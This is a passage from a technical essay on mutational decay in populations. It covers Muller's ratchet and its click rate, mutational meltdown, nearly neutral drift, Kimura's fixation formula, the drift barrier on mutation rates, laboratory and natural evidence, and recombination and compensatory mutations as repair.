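So the product n0·s matters more than n0. If two populations each have 1,000 individuals in the fittest class, the one with s = 0.05 has a product of 50 and keeps that class for a very long time, while the one with s = 0.001 has a product of 1 and the ratchet turns. Neher and Shraiman (2012), in *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet*, reach the same conclusion by measuring time in units of 1/s, which leaves only U/s and N·s in the equations, so n0 alone cannot determine the rate.

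### The parameter γ and its regimes

Etheridge and colleagues found another quantity that separates slow ratchets from fast ones:

γ = U / (s ln(NU))

In terms of γ, the size of the fittest class is n0 = N(NU)^(−γ). By their rule of thumb, if γ is below 1/2, the click rate is exponentially small in (NU)^(1−γ), and in practice the ratchet does not click. If γ is between 1/2 and 1, the rate per generation follows a power law and is on the order of N^(γ−1)U^γ, which equals 1/n0. The typical wait between clicks is therefore proportional to n0, as Haigh had found. If γ is above 1 and NU is large, n0 is less than one individual, clicks are frequent, and the rule no longer applies.

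For N = 10,000 and U = 0.1, the three cases fall into three different regimes:

| s | U/s | n0 | n0·s | γ | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 1,350 | 68 | 0.29 | Practically never |
| 0.02 | 5 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.72 | Every few hundred generations |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 1.45 | Frequent |

γ depends on population size only logarithmically. With s = 0.02, a tenfold larger population lowers γ from 0.72 to 0.54, and γ reaches 1/2 at about 220,000 individuals. With s = 0.01, even 66 million individuals would leave γ at 0.64, although n0·s would then be about 30 and clicks would be very rare. γ is a poor guide in such large populations because, as Etheridge and colleagues note, the change from rare to frequent clicks moves to higher values of γ as NU grows. They calculate that at γ = 0.7, selection visibly holds the fittest class in place only if NU exceeds about four million.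 For the moderate values of NU they had in mind, 1/2 is a good working boundary, and their simulations, mostly with 100,000 individuals or fewer, support it.

In the third case the population never reaches a balance. Rouzine, Brunet and Wilke (2007), in *The traveling wave approach to asexual evolution*, treat the population as a wave, in which the histogram of mutation numbers keeps its shape while moving at a steady speed towards more mutations. Deterministic equations describe the bulk of the wave, but the fittest class has to be modelled as random because its few individuals limit how fast the whole wave moves. The method assumes that the fittest individuals carry many fewer mutations than average.

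### The delayed response of mean fitness

When the fittest class shrinks by chance, it tends to recover only after the population's mean fitness falls, which increases the class's advantage. This fall is delayed because a smaller fittest class first produces fewer offspring with one mutation, which then produce fewer with two, and the shortfall must pass through many classes before it reaches the bulk of the population. Neher and Shraiman show that the delay is proportional to log(U/s)/s generations. During that time almost nothing pushes the fittest class back up, so it is more likely to be lost.

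One of their simulations had 50 million individuals, U = 0.1 and s = 0.01, which gives a fittest class of about 2,270. The class stayed near that size for a long time, with only rare and brief departures from it. Its final decline to zero took a few hundred generations.

Earlier formulas had assumed that mean fitness responds at once, and they often missed the simulated click rate by a large factor. Neher and Shraiman's formula for the mean time between clicks, in generations, is

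T ≈ 2.5ζ / (α s √(n0·s)) × e^(α·n0·s)

ζ is a number that depends only on U/s, and α measures how strongly selection holds the class in place. Earlier work had fixed α at 0.5 to 0.6, but Neher and Shraiman find that it falls from about 0.8 to 0.3 as U/s rises from 1 to 30. Because α is in the exponent, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3 when n0·s = 20 makes the exponential factor about 400 times smaller. In simulations of 100 million generations each, the formula captured how the rate depends on n0·s, and Neher and Shraiman expect it to be accurate to within about a factor of two.

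The formula applies where n0·s is well above 1. For s = 0.05 in the table, even α = 0.5 gives more than 10^15 generations between clicks. For s = 0.02, the formula is at the edge of its validity and gives about 500 generations, not far from the 360 given by Haigh's formula.

### What mathematicians have proved

No one has an exact formula for the click rate, even in Haigh's simple model. Audiffren and Pardoux (2013), in *Muller's ratchet clicks in finite time*, proved that the continuous-time version of the ratchet is certain to click eventually, whatever the population size, mutation rate and selection coefficient. The same is true of Haigh's original model, because in every generation there is a probability of (1 − e^(−U))^N that all the new individuals gain a mutation. This probability is about 6 in 100 billion for ten individuals and U = 0.1, and less than 10^(−10,000) for 10,000 individuals.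 A ratchet that needs 10^15 generations for one click has no practical effect, even though it is certain to click.

Igelbrink, Smadi and Wakolbinger (2025), in *The tournament ratchet's clicktime process, and metastability in a Moran model*, study the spacing of clicks in the *tournament ratchet*. In this variant, an individual with fewer mutations than another has the same advantage whether the difference is one mutation or five, while in Haigh's model a difference of five gives a much larger advantage. This makes the mathematics easier because changes in the size of the fittest class depend only on its current size. In the classical ratchet they also depend on the average number of mutations, and so on every other class.

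They show that the fittest class of a slow tournament ratchet is *metastable*, meaning that it fluctuates around a fixed size for a very long time, as if in permanent equilibrium, and then collapses quickly. For a population of 10,000 with a selective advantage of 0.02 and a mutation rate of 0.01, that size is 5,000, and the class is in danger of rapid extinction only if it falls to about 100. The clicks form a Poisson process, so the chance of a click doesn't depend on how long the population has gone without one. The proof also gives an explicit formula for the average time between clicks.

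Igelbrink and colleagues say that the classical ratchet does not yet have a complete and rigorous solution. The 2023 work on the two versions showed that, with suitably matched parameters, the tournament model's fittest class behaves like a standard approximation of the classical one. Both versions change from rare to frequent clicks at γ = 1/2, but their waiting times differ, so the newer formula does not apply directly to the classical ratchet.

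Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026) study the classical ratchet in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*. They start from an infinite population, which has an exact solution, and calculate how a small amount of drift changes that solution. This gives the expected size of each class and the expected mean number of mutations at any fixed time, with an error that shrinks as the square of the drift. The key quantity is again n0·s, which they call ψ. When ψ is large, clicks are rare on a timescale of ln(U/s)/s generations. This last result relies on extending their theorem to large U/s, a step they have not yet justified rigorously, though their simulations agree with it. In one set of simulations, with N = 10,000, U = 0.04 and s = 0.01, ψ is only 1.8, and 942 of 1,000 populations had clicked by generation 2,000. They write that a general formula for the click rate "seems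 out of reach".

### Mutational meltdown

Haigh's model holds the population at N however bad its genomes become. In 1990 Michael Lynch and Wilfried Gabriel removed that assumption. In their model, a population stays at the size its environment can support as long as the average individual leaves more than one surviving offspring. Each click of the ratchet lowers that number, and once it falls below one, the population shrinks. A smaller population has a smaller fittest class, so it loses that class sooner, which lowers fitness further and shrinks the population faster. Lynch and Gabriel called this feedback *mutational meltdown*.

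The middle case of the table has 10,000 individuals and s = 0.02. If a flawless individual would leave ten surviving offspring given enough room, the average at mutation-selection balance is about nine. Each click reduces this average by 2%, so it takes about 110 clicks to fall below one. At 360 to 500 generations per click, that is 40,000 to 55,000 generations, during which the population stays at 10,000. It then shrinks by 2% per generation and is gone within about 470 generations, or sooner with further clicks. A census would therefore have shown no decline for about 99% of the population's history.

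This population would pass the extinction test for viruses, in which a lineage dies out if R e^(−U) is less than 1. Here R is 10 and U is 0.1, so the product is about 9. But the test assumes that the fittest class survives, and the ratchet removes one fittest class after another, each of which leaves fewer offspring than the last.

### Experiments with bottlenecks

Experimenters make the ratchet turn fast enough to observe by forcing a population through repeated *bottlenecks*, in which only one or a few individuals found the next population. In 1990 Lin Chao did this with φ6, an RNA virus that infects bacteria. A single φ6 particle makes a visible hole in a layer of bacteria, filled with its descendants. Chao took one particle at random from the hole to start the next one, and repeated this 40 times in each of 20 lineages. Their average fitness fell by 22%, or about 0.6% per transfer. Mutations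 that restored or compensated for lost fitness evidently did not keep up with the losses.

RNA viruses mutate unusually fast, so Dan Andersson and Diarmaid Hughes repeated the test in 1996 with *Salmonella typhimurium*, a bacterium with an ordinary mutation rate. They passed 444 lineages through repeated single-cell bottlenecks for about 1,700 generations. Five lineages, about 1%, grew noticeably more slowly by the end.

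That share may look small because the assay could detect only large effects. From the same experiment, Andersson and Hughes estimated a mutation rate of 0.3 to 1.5 per billion letters per generation. In a genome of 4.8 million letters, this amounts to roughly 2 to 12 mutations per lineage over the 1,700 generations. Most lineages must therefore have acquired mutations that did not visibly change their growth, and the experiment cannot show whether these were harmless or did harm too small to measure.

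Both experiments confirm two premises of the ratchet, that harmful mutations arise often enough to matter and that reversals are too rare to undo the damage when selection is weak. They do not test the formulas for the ratchet's speed, because a colony that grows from one cell for nearly thirty generations has an effective population size of about 14. At that size, the experimenter's random choice of a founder is enough to remove the fittest class, even without a slow imbalance between mutation and selection. For larger populations, the direct evidence for the predicted click rates comes from computer simulations.

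### Evidence from nature

*Buchnera* is a bacterium that has lived inside aphid cells for more than 100 million years. Mothers pass a small number of the bacteria to their offspring, which creates a bottleneck in every host generation, and *Buchnera* from different aphids have almost no chance to recombine. In 1996 Nancy Moran found that *Buchnera* genes had changed faster than those of free-living relatives, with most of the excess in changes that alter proteins. She also found that a ribosomal RNA gene had changed faster in five groups of bacteria that had independently come to live inside animal cells.

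A higher mutation rate would have sped up silent changes, which leave proteins unchanged, as much as changes that alter proteins. Moran therefore concluded that selection had become too weak to remove slightly harmful changes, and attributed this to the ratchet. The data fit that explanation well but do not prove it, since drift can spread mildly harmful mutations in small populations even without the loss of a fittest class. *Buchnera*'s shrunken genome, about a seventh the size of its relative *Escherichia coli*'s, is weaker evidence, because a bacterium that gets most of what it needs from its host can lose many genes without harm. *Buchnera* has also survived all this time, so any decay has been slow or something has limited it.

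The Amazon molly, *Poecilia formosa*, is a small all-female fish of Texas and Mexico. It descends from a cross between two related species, probably 40,000 to 100,000 years ago. Its eggs need the sperm of a related species to start developing, but the embryo normally discards the father's genes and inherits the mother's genome whole. Loewe and Lamatsch (2008), in *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, calculated how long the ratchet would take to drive such a species extinct. They combined existing formulas with 24,251 simulations, and assumed 10,000 to 10 million females, a generation time of about one year and a maximum of about 500 offspring per female.

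For each value of U, the time to extinction is shortest at an intermediate selection coefficient. If mutations are much more harmful than this, the fittest class is large and the ratchet rarely clicks. Much milder mutations make it click often, but each click reduces fitness only slightly.

| U | Shortest time to extinction (years) | Most dangerous s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 million | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 200,000 | 0.005 |
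| 0.1 | 50,000 | 0.005 to 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.1 |

Loewe and Lamatsch's best estimate for the fish is U = 0.4, and at that rate it would have gone extinct within a few thousand years of its origin. Even a population of ten million females would not have saved it. They call the conflict between this prediction and the age of the species a *genomic decay paradox*. They found little sign of decay in the one fitness measure they could check, since females carried about as many embryos as females of one parental species. There were no comparable data on lifespan or the survival of the young.

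Ten years later, Wesley Warren, Manfred Schartl and colleagues published the fish's genome and reported few signs of degeneration. Its two copies of each chromosome differed about ten times as much as those of the parental species because of the original cross. The team suggested that this variety helps to explain the fish's unexpected vigour.

The standard model with the best available numbers predicted an extinction of this fish that has not happened, so either some of the inputs are wrong or something slows the ratchet. U is the most doubtful input because no one has measured it directly in this species, and a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.4 would remove the conflict. Loewe and Lamatsch think their mutation estimate is unlikely to be that far off, and list mechanisms that could slow the ratchet, including compensatory mutations and fragments of the father's DNA that occasionally stay in the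 embryo. Epistasis could also slow it if each further mutation does more harm than the last.

### The conditions for a ratchet

Etheridge and colleagues call their own model "very naive" from a biological point of view, since real mutations differ in their effects and not all are harmful. Some of its assumptions merely simplify the calculation, but a lineage has no ratchet, or only a very slow one, unless it meets these conditions:

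- Offspring inherit the whole genome from one parent, and nothing mixes parts of different lines.
- Harmful mutations keep arising, and almost none of them reverse. No stored copy of an earlier genome re-enters the population.
- Each mutation does a little harm. Very harmful ones do not accumulate, and harmless ones cost nothing when they do.
- The population is finite, and its fittest class is small enough for chance to empty it. As a guide, n0·s is around 1 or below.
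- Improvements are too rare to make up for the losses. Haigh's model contains none at all.
- There are enough generations for many clicks. One click costs only a fraction s of fitness.
- For the formulas, though not for the ratchet as such, U and N stay constant, and every mutation costs the same fraction s however many others are present.
- For a meltdown, the size of the population must also depend on how many surviving offspring its members leave. A population that something outside it keeps at a constant size loses fitness without shrinking.

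## The drift of nearly neutral mutations

After a click of Muller's ratchet, the working version of each gene may still exist somewhere in the population, and recombination can then bring these versions back together in one genome. Recombination cannot help once a harmful mutation has reached *fixation*, meaning that every individual carries it, because no partner has the working version to contribute. Selection makes fixation extremely rare for seriously harmful mutations, but mildly harmful ones fix regularly in both sexual and asexual species.

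### Kimura's fixation probability

In a *haploid* population each individual has one copy of every gene. Let x be the frequency of a mutation that changes fitness by a fraction s, which is positive for an improvement and negative for a flaw. Selection changes x by an average of sx(1−x) per generation, and the random choice of parents gives this change a variance of x(1−x)/N. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treated x as changing continuously and looked for u(x), the probability that a mutation at frequency x eventually fixes. This probability must equal its own average one generation later, which leads to the equation

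u″ = −2Ns u′

A mutation at frequency 0 can't fix and one at frequency 1 already has, so the solution is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Kimura's own example was a *diploid* population, with two copies of each gene per individual, where 4Ns replaces 2Ns. He noted that the general result also applies to haploid and asexual organisms.

A new mutation exists in one copy, so its frequency is 1/N. If it is harmful and s now stands for the size of the harm, the formula becomes, for small s,

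u ≈ 2s / (e^(2Ns) − 1)

A neutral mutation fixes with probability 1/N, since each of the N individuals has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population. Dividing by 1/N gives the harmful mutation's chance relative to a neutral one:

2Ns / (e^(2Ns) − 1)

A harmful mutation with Ns = 0.1 is 90% as likely to become fixed as a neutral one, so selection hardly affects the outcome. The figure falls to 31% at Ns = 1 and only 0.05% at Ns = 5. Starting from Ns = 1, a fivefold increase in harm makes fixation about 700 times rarer, whereas a tenfold decrease only triples its chance.

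Chance also eliminates most beneficial mutations. In a large population, a new mutation with a small fitness advantage s survives with a probability of about 2s, so one with a 1% advantage is lost about 98% of the time.

Kimura's formula treats one mutation at a time. As *From Bad to Good* points out, it assumes that nothing else changes in the mutant's descendants before the mutation fixes or disappears. Without recombination, this assumption often fails, because a mutation spreads or disappears with the whole genome in which it arose.

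### The most damaging size of flaw

Each generation, NU new harmful mutations arise in the population. If they all have the same effect s, the number that eventually fix is NU times the fixation probability, and each one costs the whole population a fraction s of its fitness. The average loss per generation is therefore

U × s × 2Ns / (e^(2Ns) − 1)

For N = 10,000 and U = 0.1, with enough recombination for mutations to have separate fates, the formula gives these losses over 100,000 generations:

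| Ns | Cost of one mutation (s) | Fixation relative to neutral | Mutations fixed | Fitness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001% | 99% | 9,900 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 90% | 9,030 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.008% | 40% | 4,050 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 7.5% | 750 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 5 | 0.2% |

The smallest flaws fix most often but reduce fitness too little to matter much, and the largest almost never fix. The loss of fitness is greatest when 2Ns is about 1.6, or s is about 0.8/N. *Genetic load and extinction in peripheral populations* likewise reports that, in theory, moderately harmful mutations contribute most to the extinction of small populations.

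The most damaging effect size depends only on N here, whereas in Muller's ratchet it depends on U. In a population ten times larger, it is ten times smaller. When all mutations have this effect size, the fitness loss is about 0.32U/N per generation, and no mixture of effect sizes can exceed this as long as mutations spread or disappear independently of one another. With U = 0.1, a population of 10,000 therefore takes at least 214,000 generations to lose half its fitness, and a population of 100 takes at least 2,100.

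In an asexual population with the same N and U, mutations that each lower fitness by 2% make Muller's ratchet click every 360 to 500 generations, so fitness falls at least twelve times as fast as in the table's worst case. With free recombination, a mutation of that size has an Ns of 200 and in practice never fixes. Recombination therefore protects the population against flaws of 2% but not against flaws of 0.008%.

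### Ohta's nearly neutral theory

Tomoko Ohta's 1973 proposal grew out of a problem with Kimura's neutral theory, which holds that most genetic changes that spread through a species have no effect on fitness. Under that theory alone, species with larger populations should have much more genetic variation. *Contaminant driven genetic erosion and associated hypotheses on alleles loss* notes that variation is instead much the same whatever the population size.

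Ohta assumed that many mutations are slightly harmful. Whether such a mutation behaves as neutral depends on population size. One that reduces fitness by 0.001% has an Ns of 0.1 in a population of 10,000 and fixes almost as often as a neutral one. In a population of a million, its Ns is 10 and it fixes about 25 million times less often than a neutral one. Large populations produce more mutations but also remove more of them, which keeps their variation lower than the neutral theory predicts.

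Beichman, Zhu and Harris (2024), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, credit the nearly neutral theory with explaining a broad range of differences between large and small populations. Biologists still disagree about how much of the genetic change in particular species, including humans, comes from drift and how much from adaptation.

### Why have we not died 100 times over?

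If slightly harmful mutations fix all the time, a species with a large genome should collect an enormous number of them. Kondrashov (1995), in *Contamination of the Genome by Very Slightly Deleterious Mutations*, worked out how many. In a diploid species, selection has little effect on mutations with s below about 1/(4N). If mutation is about equally frequent in both directions, half of the affected sites will then carry the worse letter. A mutation with s below 1/G, where G is the number of letters in the genome, does too little harm to matter even if it occurs at every site. Kondrashov called the range between 1/G and 1/(4N) dangerous.

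Many vertebrates have an effective population size of about 10,000 and a genome of about a billion letters, so the dangerous range of s runs from one in a billion to one in 40,000. Suppose that 10% of sites fall in this range, with an average s of one in a million. An individual has two copies of each of these 100 million sites, and half of the copies are flawed. The individual therefore carries 100 million flaws that each reduce fitness by a millionth. Together they amount to 100 *lethal equivalents*, where one lethal equivalent is a set of mutations whose reductions in fitness add up to one. If the effects multiply independently, the individual's fitness is e^(−100) times that of a flawless one. This is the reason for the question in Kondrashov's title of why we have not "died 100 times over".

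He considered two answers promising. One is soft selection, which Charlesworth (2013), in *Data from: Why we are not dead 100 times over*, describes as competition between individuals for a limited resource whose abundance determines how many can live. Everybody shares most of the flawed sites, so those sites put nobody at a disadvantage, and the calculation compares individuals with a flawless one who does not exist. This answer works for flaws that matter only in competition, but Bergen (2015), in *Mutation load under additive fitness effects*, objects that many mutations probably harm an embryo's development however fit its neighbours are.

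Kondrashov's other answer is *synergistic epistasis*, in which each additional flaw does more harm than the last. Once enough flaws accumulate, the next one has an Ns well above 1, and selection starts to remove it. In Bergen's version, each mutation subtracts the same amount of fitness instead of the same fraction, so it takes a larger fraction from an individual that is already weak. Bergen's calculation covers mutations at mutation-selection balance, not fixed ones. For the human estimate of U = 2.2, it gives a mean fitness of 31%, compared with 11% when the effects multiply, so about three offspring are needed per surviving adult instead of about nine.

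Charlesworth adds stabilising selection, which favours an intermediate value of a trait. A mutation that increases height, for example, is harmful in a population that is too tall but useful in one that is too short, so flaws partly cancel. Charlesworth calculates that weak stabilising selection at very many sites causes only a modest loss of fitness, but warns that this kind of selection may be very difficult to distinguish from soft selection. In *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026) consider this type of answer unrealistic because it assumes that no mutation is harmful under all circumstances.

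Matheson, Hernández and colleagues argue that a few beneficial mutations of larger effect can offset many small harmful ones, an answer that Kondrashov had ruled out. They tested this by simulating a whole genome with a human-like mutation rate (*Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, 2025). Over 200,000 generations, 56,255 harmful and 6,387 beneficial mutations fixed, but the average beneficial one had an effect about 100 times larger, so fitness rose overall. The fixed harmful mutations reduced fitness by 0.004% each on average, compared with 0.9% for new ones. At the effective population size of about 7,500 that one of their simulations produced, a 0.004% reduction corresponds to a 4Ns of about 1.2, close to the most damaging size in Kimura's formula. Offsetting the harmful mutations also slowed adaptation to a changing environment, by 13%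 on average at U = 2 and by 55% at U = 10.

The result depends on how common beneficial mutations are and how much they help, and neither is well known. With one beneficial mutation for every 100 harmful ones and an average benefit of 0.1%, Mawass and colleagues calculate that gains and losses balance at an effective population size of about 3,700. Below that size, fitness declines. As the population shrinks, more harmful mutations fix and fewer beneficial ones arise, and near the balance point these two effects are almost equally strong.

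### The drift barrier

A mutation that improves fitness by much less than 1/N fares like a neutral one, so selection stops improving a trait once only such small gains remain. This limit is known as the *drift barrier*. Michael Lynch applied the idea to the mutation rate to explain why no species copies its genome perfectly, even though selection should favour ever more accurate copying because most mutations with any effect are harmful.

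In a sexual species, recombination soon separates a *mutator*, a variant that raises the mutation rate, from the mutations it causes. A mutator therefore reduces fitness by about as much as the extra mutations of a single generation do, according to an estimate by Lynch that Beichman and colleagues report. If a mutator adds 0.01 to U and the average mutation reduces fitness by 0.1%, the mutator reduces fitness by 0.001%. In a population of 10,000, Ns is then 0.1, so the mutator can spread almost freely. If the mutation rate climbs too far, further mutators do enough harm for selection to remove them, and if the rate drops below the barrier, drift lets it rise again.

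Without recombination, a mutator stays linked to all the harmful mutations it causes, so the barrier is lower. James and Jain (2016), in *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, calculated how low U can fall in an asexual population before further improvements become effectively neutral. When mutations are harmful enough for selection to act on them (Ns well above 1), this limit is proportional to 1/N. When they are milder (Ns well below 1), it is proportional to 1/(sN²), so a population ten times larger can reach a rate 100 times lower. Preliminary simulations matched both relations.

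Across all life, mutation rates per letter vary about a thousandfold and are lower in species with larger effective populations, as the theory predicts. Humans have 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per letter per generation, and mice, whose effective population is much larger, have 3.5 to 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Beichman and colleagues also see strong support for the drift barrier in a 2023 comparison of 68 vertebrates by Lucie Bergeron and colleagues, which found a significant negative correlation between mutation rate and effective population size.

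de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?*, accept the broad pattern but doubt that it explains the differences among mammals or even among vertebrates. Population size varies much less within these groups, and the evidence there is less clear. They also find rates per generation strikingly similar across animals, at roughly 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per letter, although generation times differ a thousandfold. They argue that drift alone would not produce such constancy.

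One explanation, from Zhu and colleagues, involves mutators that add mutations each year rather than each generation. Long-lived animals tend to have small populations, which weakens selection against a mutator. But the mutator also has more time to cause mutations before its carrier reproduces, which makes it more harmful. The two effects could roughly cancel and leave similar rates per generation. The vertebrate correlation doesn't settle the question, because Bergeron's team also found higher rates in species with long generations and few offspring, and these species tend to have small populations.

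A rival theory holds that copying remains imperfect because checking and repair take time and energy. In support, RNA viruses show a trade-off between accuracy and speed. Beichman and colleagues conclude that, outside viruses, the time and energy required for accuracy explain at most a small part of the variation in mutation rates.

### Evolving mutation rates in the laboratory

Wei, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, tested the drift barrier by growing *E. coli* for 1,000 days under different bottlenecks. Each day they diluted some cultures tenfold, others 10,000-fold and others 10-million-fold, which gave effective population sizes of about 2.5 billion, 7.5 million and 1,300. They used a normal strain and one without a working mismatch-repair system, which corrects copying errors. The second strain's initial mutation rate was about 70 times higher.

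In the normal strain, the rate of single-letter mutations did not change significantly in the largest populations, but rose to about 1.3 times the original in the medium-sized ones and 1.5 times in the smallest. In the repair-deficient strain, it fell by 17% in the medium-sized populations and by 42% in the smallest. Wei and colleagues consider these results broadly consistent with the drift barrier, because the rate drifted upwards in smaller populations of the normal strain and selection lowered the excessive rate in the repair-deficient strain.

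The support is weaker than it looks. The repair-deficient strain improved most in the smallest populations, where selection should have been least effective. But these populations also had more generations in which to change, about 23 a day against three in the largest. In the middle populations, drift alone could not have spread a mutator in the roughly 13,000 generations available, since that takes on the order of N generations. The mutator probably spread there alongside beneficial mutations. Wei and colleagues offer the same explanation for cultures that received fresh food only every ten days, in which the normal strain's mutation rate rose about 120-fold.

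Wei and colleagues also reject a 2021 claim by Haoxuan Liu and Jianzhi Zhang that yeast data had falsified the drift barrier. The mutation rate had risen in 10 of the 13 yeast strains, and Wei and colleagues argue that drift around a barrier would produce this result. That is a reasonable defence, but a theory that allows mutation rates to vary several-fold in either direction is hard to refute with small changes in a few strains.

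### Mutation-accumulation experiments

To measure harmful mutations directly, researchers have to prevent selection from removing them. In a *mutation-accumulation experiment*, they start many parallel lines from nearly identical ancestors and pass each line through one or a few randomly chosen individuals every generation, or every few dozen generations in bacteria. These extreme bottlenecks help to retain harmful mutations (Drake 2012, *Contrasting Mutation Rates from Specific-Locus and Long-Term Mutation-Accumulation Procedures*). The virus and *Salmonella* experiments on Muller's ratchet used the same design.

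At an effective population size of about 14, as in the *Salmonella* lines, Kimura's formula implies that a mutation that reduces fitness by 1% fixes at about 87% of the neutral rate, while one that reduces it by 20% fixes at about 2%. The lines therefore accumulate mildly harmful mutations almost as fast as neutral ones, but rarely accumulate severe ones.

Before researchers could sequence whole genomes, they inferred the number of mutations from fitness alone, using the Bateman-Mukai method. If mutations arise at rate U per generation and each lowers fitness by a, then after t generations the average line has lost Uta in fitness, and the variance between lines has grown to Uta². Dividing the square of the loss by the variance gives Ut, the average number of mutations per line, and dividing the variance by the loss gives a.

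Real mutations differ in their effects, which biases both estimates. If half of all mutations reduce fitness by 0.1% and half by 3.9%, the method finds only about half the true number and puts the average reduction at 3.8% instead of 2%, because mutations with large effects account for most of the variance. *Spontaneous Mutation Accumulation in Multiple Strains of the Green Alga, Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* therefore treats its estimates of U as lower bounds and its estimates of the average effect as upper bounds. Across the alga's strains and two rounds of fitness tests, estimates of U ranged from 0.00003 to 0.012, and the largest estimated average effect on growth rate was more than thirty times the smallest.

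In the classic bacterial experiment, Travis Kibota and Michael Lynch estimated in 1996 that *E. coli* acquires at least 0.0002 harmful mutations per genome per generation, each reducing fitness by at most about 1% on average. Together these figures imply that fitness falls by about two millionths per generation, or 0.2% per thousand generations. *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* uses this mutation rate in its simulations and reports similar or slightly lower values for other bacteria, while estimates for yeast range from 0.00005 in diploid strains to 0.001 in haploid ones.

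Sequencing now lets researchers count mutations whether or not they affect fitness. The normal *E. coli* strain in the study by Wei and colleagues made 3.5 errors per ten billion letters, or about 0.0016 per genome of 4.6 million letters. Kibota and Lynch's figure is about an eighth of that. The rest of the mutations were either harmless or too mild for a fitness test to detect, and the experiments can't show how many were of each kind. Bacteria also differ greatly in how fast they mutate. *Elevated rates and biased spectra of mutations* describes lines of *Lactobacillus acidophilus* that gained about 46 single-letter mutations each in 1,171 generations, at a rate roughly 90 times that of *E. coli*.

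No fitness test of a laboratory line could measure the mildest effects one by one, so researchers have to infer them from genetic variation in natural populations. The human distribution that Matheson and colleagues used for mutations that alter proteins has a mean fitness loss of about 0.9%. The median is only about 0.06%, because a small share of very harmful mutations pulls up the mean. In the same distribution, about 28% of these mutations have a 4Ns below 1 in humans, so selection hardly affects them.

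Accumulation experiments are also a poor test of synergistic epistasis. Most show fitness falling linearly as mutations accumulate, which many biologists have read as evidence that epistasis is weak. Bergen re-analysed early fruit-fly data and found that the additive and multiplicative models fitted equally well. The two models differ clearly only when fitness falls below about 37%, which rarely happens in these experiments.

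### The conditions for nearly neutral decay

Harmful mutations fix by drift and reduce a lineage's fitness under these conditions:

- New harmful mutations keep arising, and offspring inherit them.
- Many of the mutations have an Ns of around 1 or less. Mutations with an Ns of 5 or more almost never fix, and mutations far below 1/N matter only if there are very many of them.
- Chance affects who reproduces. In organisms this is genetic drift, and in AI development noise in testing could play a similar part.
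- Once a mutation has fixed, almost nothing brings the working version back. Back mutation is rare, and no stored copy or outside relative contributes it.
- Beneficial mutations are too rare or too small to make up for the losses.
- For the formulas, N stays constant, and a mutation's effect does not change while it spreads.
- For the decay to threaten survival, the number of offspring must depend on absolute quality, not only on rank within the population.
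- For a drift barrier, changes that worsen the trait must also be more common than changes that improve it.

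## What halts, reverses or hides mutational decay

Haigh's model of the ratchet leaves out every process that could repair a genome. This may be one reason it predicted that the Amazon molly would go extinct, which has not happened. Real lineages can regain lost fitness, and the loss can slow as it proceeds. A lineage may decay in some respects while its overall fitness rises.

### Recombination as repair

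Suppose that one parent has a flaw in gene A, the other has a flaw in gene B, and each flaw reduces fitness by 2%. Every offspring takes each gene from either parent with equal probability, which gives four equally likely results:

| Gene A | Gene B | Flaws | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, from parent 2 | Working, from parent 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flawed, from parent 1 | Working, from parent 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
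| Working, from parent 2 | Flawed, from parent 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Flawed, from parent 1 | Flawed, from parent 2 | 2 | 0.96 |

The offspring's average fitness is 0.98, the same as their parents', so recombination repairs nothing on average. But it produces one genome with no flaws, which selection can favour, and another with both flaws, which a single death removes. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so clean offspring are rarer. If recombination has a 1% chance of separating the two genes, only one offspring in 200 is clean.

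Recombination on this scale can undo a click of the ratchet. Suppose a population of 10,000 with U = 0.1 and s = 0.02 has just lost its last flawless individual. If everyone then reproduces sexually, and all the flaws are in different, independently inherited genes, a child of parents with i and j flaws inherits none of them with probability 2^(−(i+j)). Averaged over all pairs of parents, this is about one child in 190, so about 50 flawless individuals appear in the next generation. Even if only one child in fifty had two parents, about one flawless individual would appear per generation, whereas a click takes hundreds of generations.

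The calculation is optimistic because members of a small population often inherit the same flaw from a common ancestor, and two parents who share a flaw cannot have a child without it.

Recombination also helps a population keep up with a changing environment. Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of the fittest*, simulated populations in which the ideal value of a trait shifts at a constant speed and individuals die sooner the further their own value is from it. Sexual populations reached the sizes that theory predicts for infinite populations. Asexual populations collapsed once the shift passed a certain speed, even when they were large enough for drift to be weak.

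Hall and colleagues trace the collapse to the loss of the ideal trait. All members of an asexual population eventually descend from its fittest individuals, so if nobody has the ideal trait, everyone will descend from second-best individuals. The population size needed to keep the ideal trait grows exponentially with the square of the speed of change. At the settings of one of their simulations, the leading term of their formula implies that a 50% faster change would require a population about 3,000 times larger.

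### Compensatory mutations

A lineage without recombination can still recover through *compensatory mutations*, which offset the harm of earlier mutations without undoing them. If a mutation distorts a protein, a change elsewhere in it may restore its shape, or a change in a partner protein can restore the fit between the two. Other mutations can increase production of the weakened protein or enable another gene to take over its task.

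Poon and Chao (2005) found that in φX174, a DNA virus that infects bacteria, about nine different mutations within the same gene can each compensate for a given harmful mutation (cited in Pfaffelhuber, Staab and Wakolbinger, 2011, *Muller's ratchet with compensatory mutations*).

Their model adds one rule to the ratchet, which is that each flaw disappears with a small probability c per generation. In an infinite population, selection reduces the mean number of flaws from θ to θ(1−s), compensation reduces it again, and mutation adds U:

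θ′ = θ(1−s)(1−c) + U

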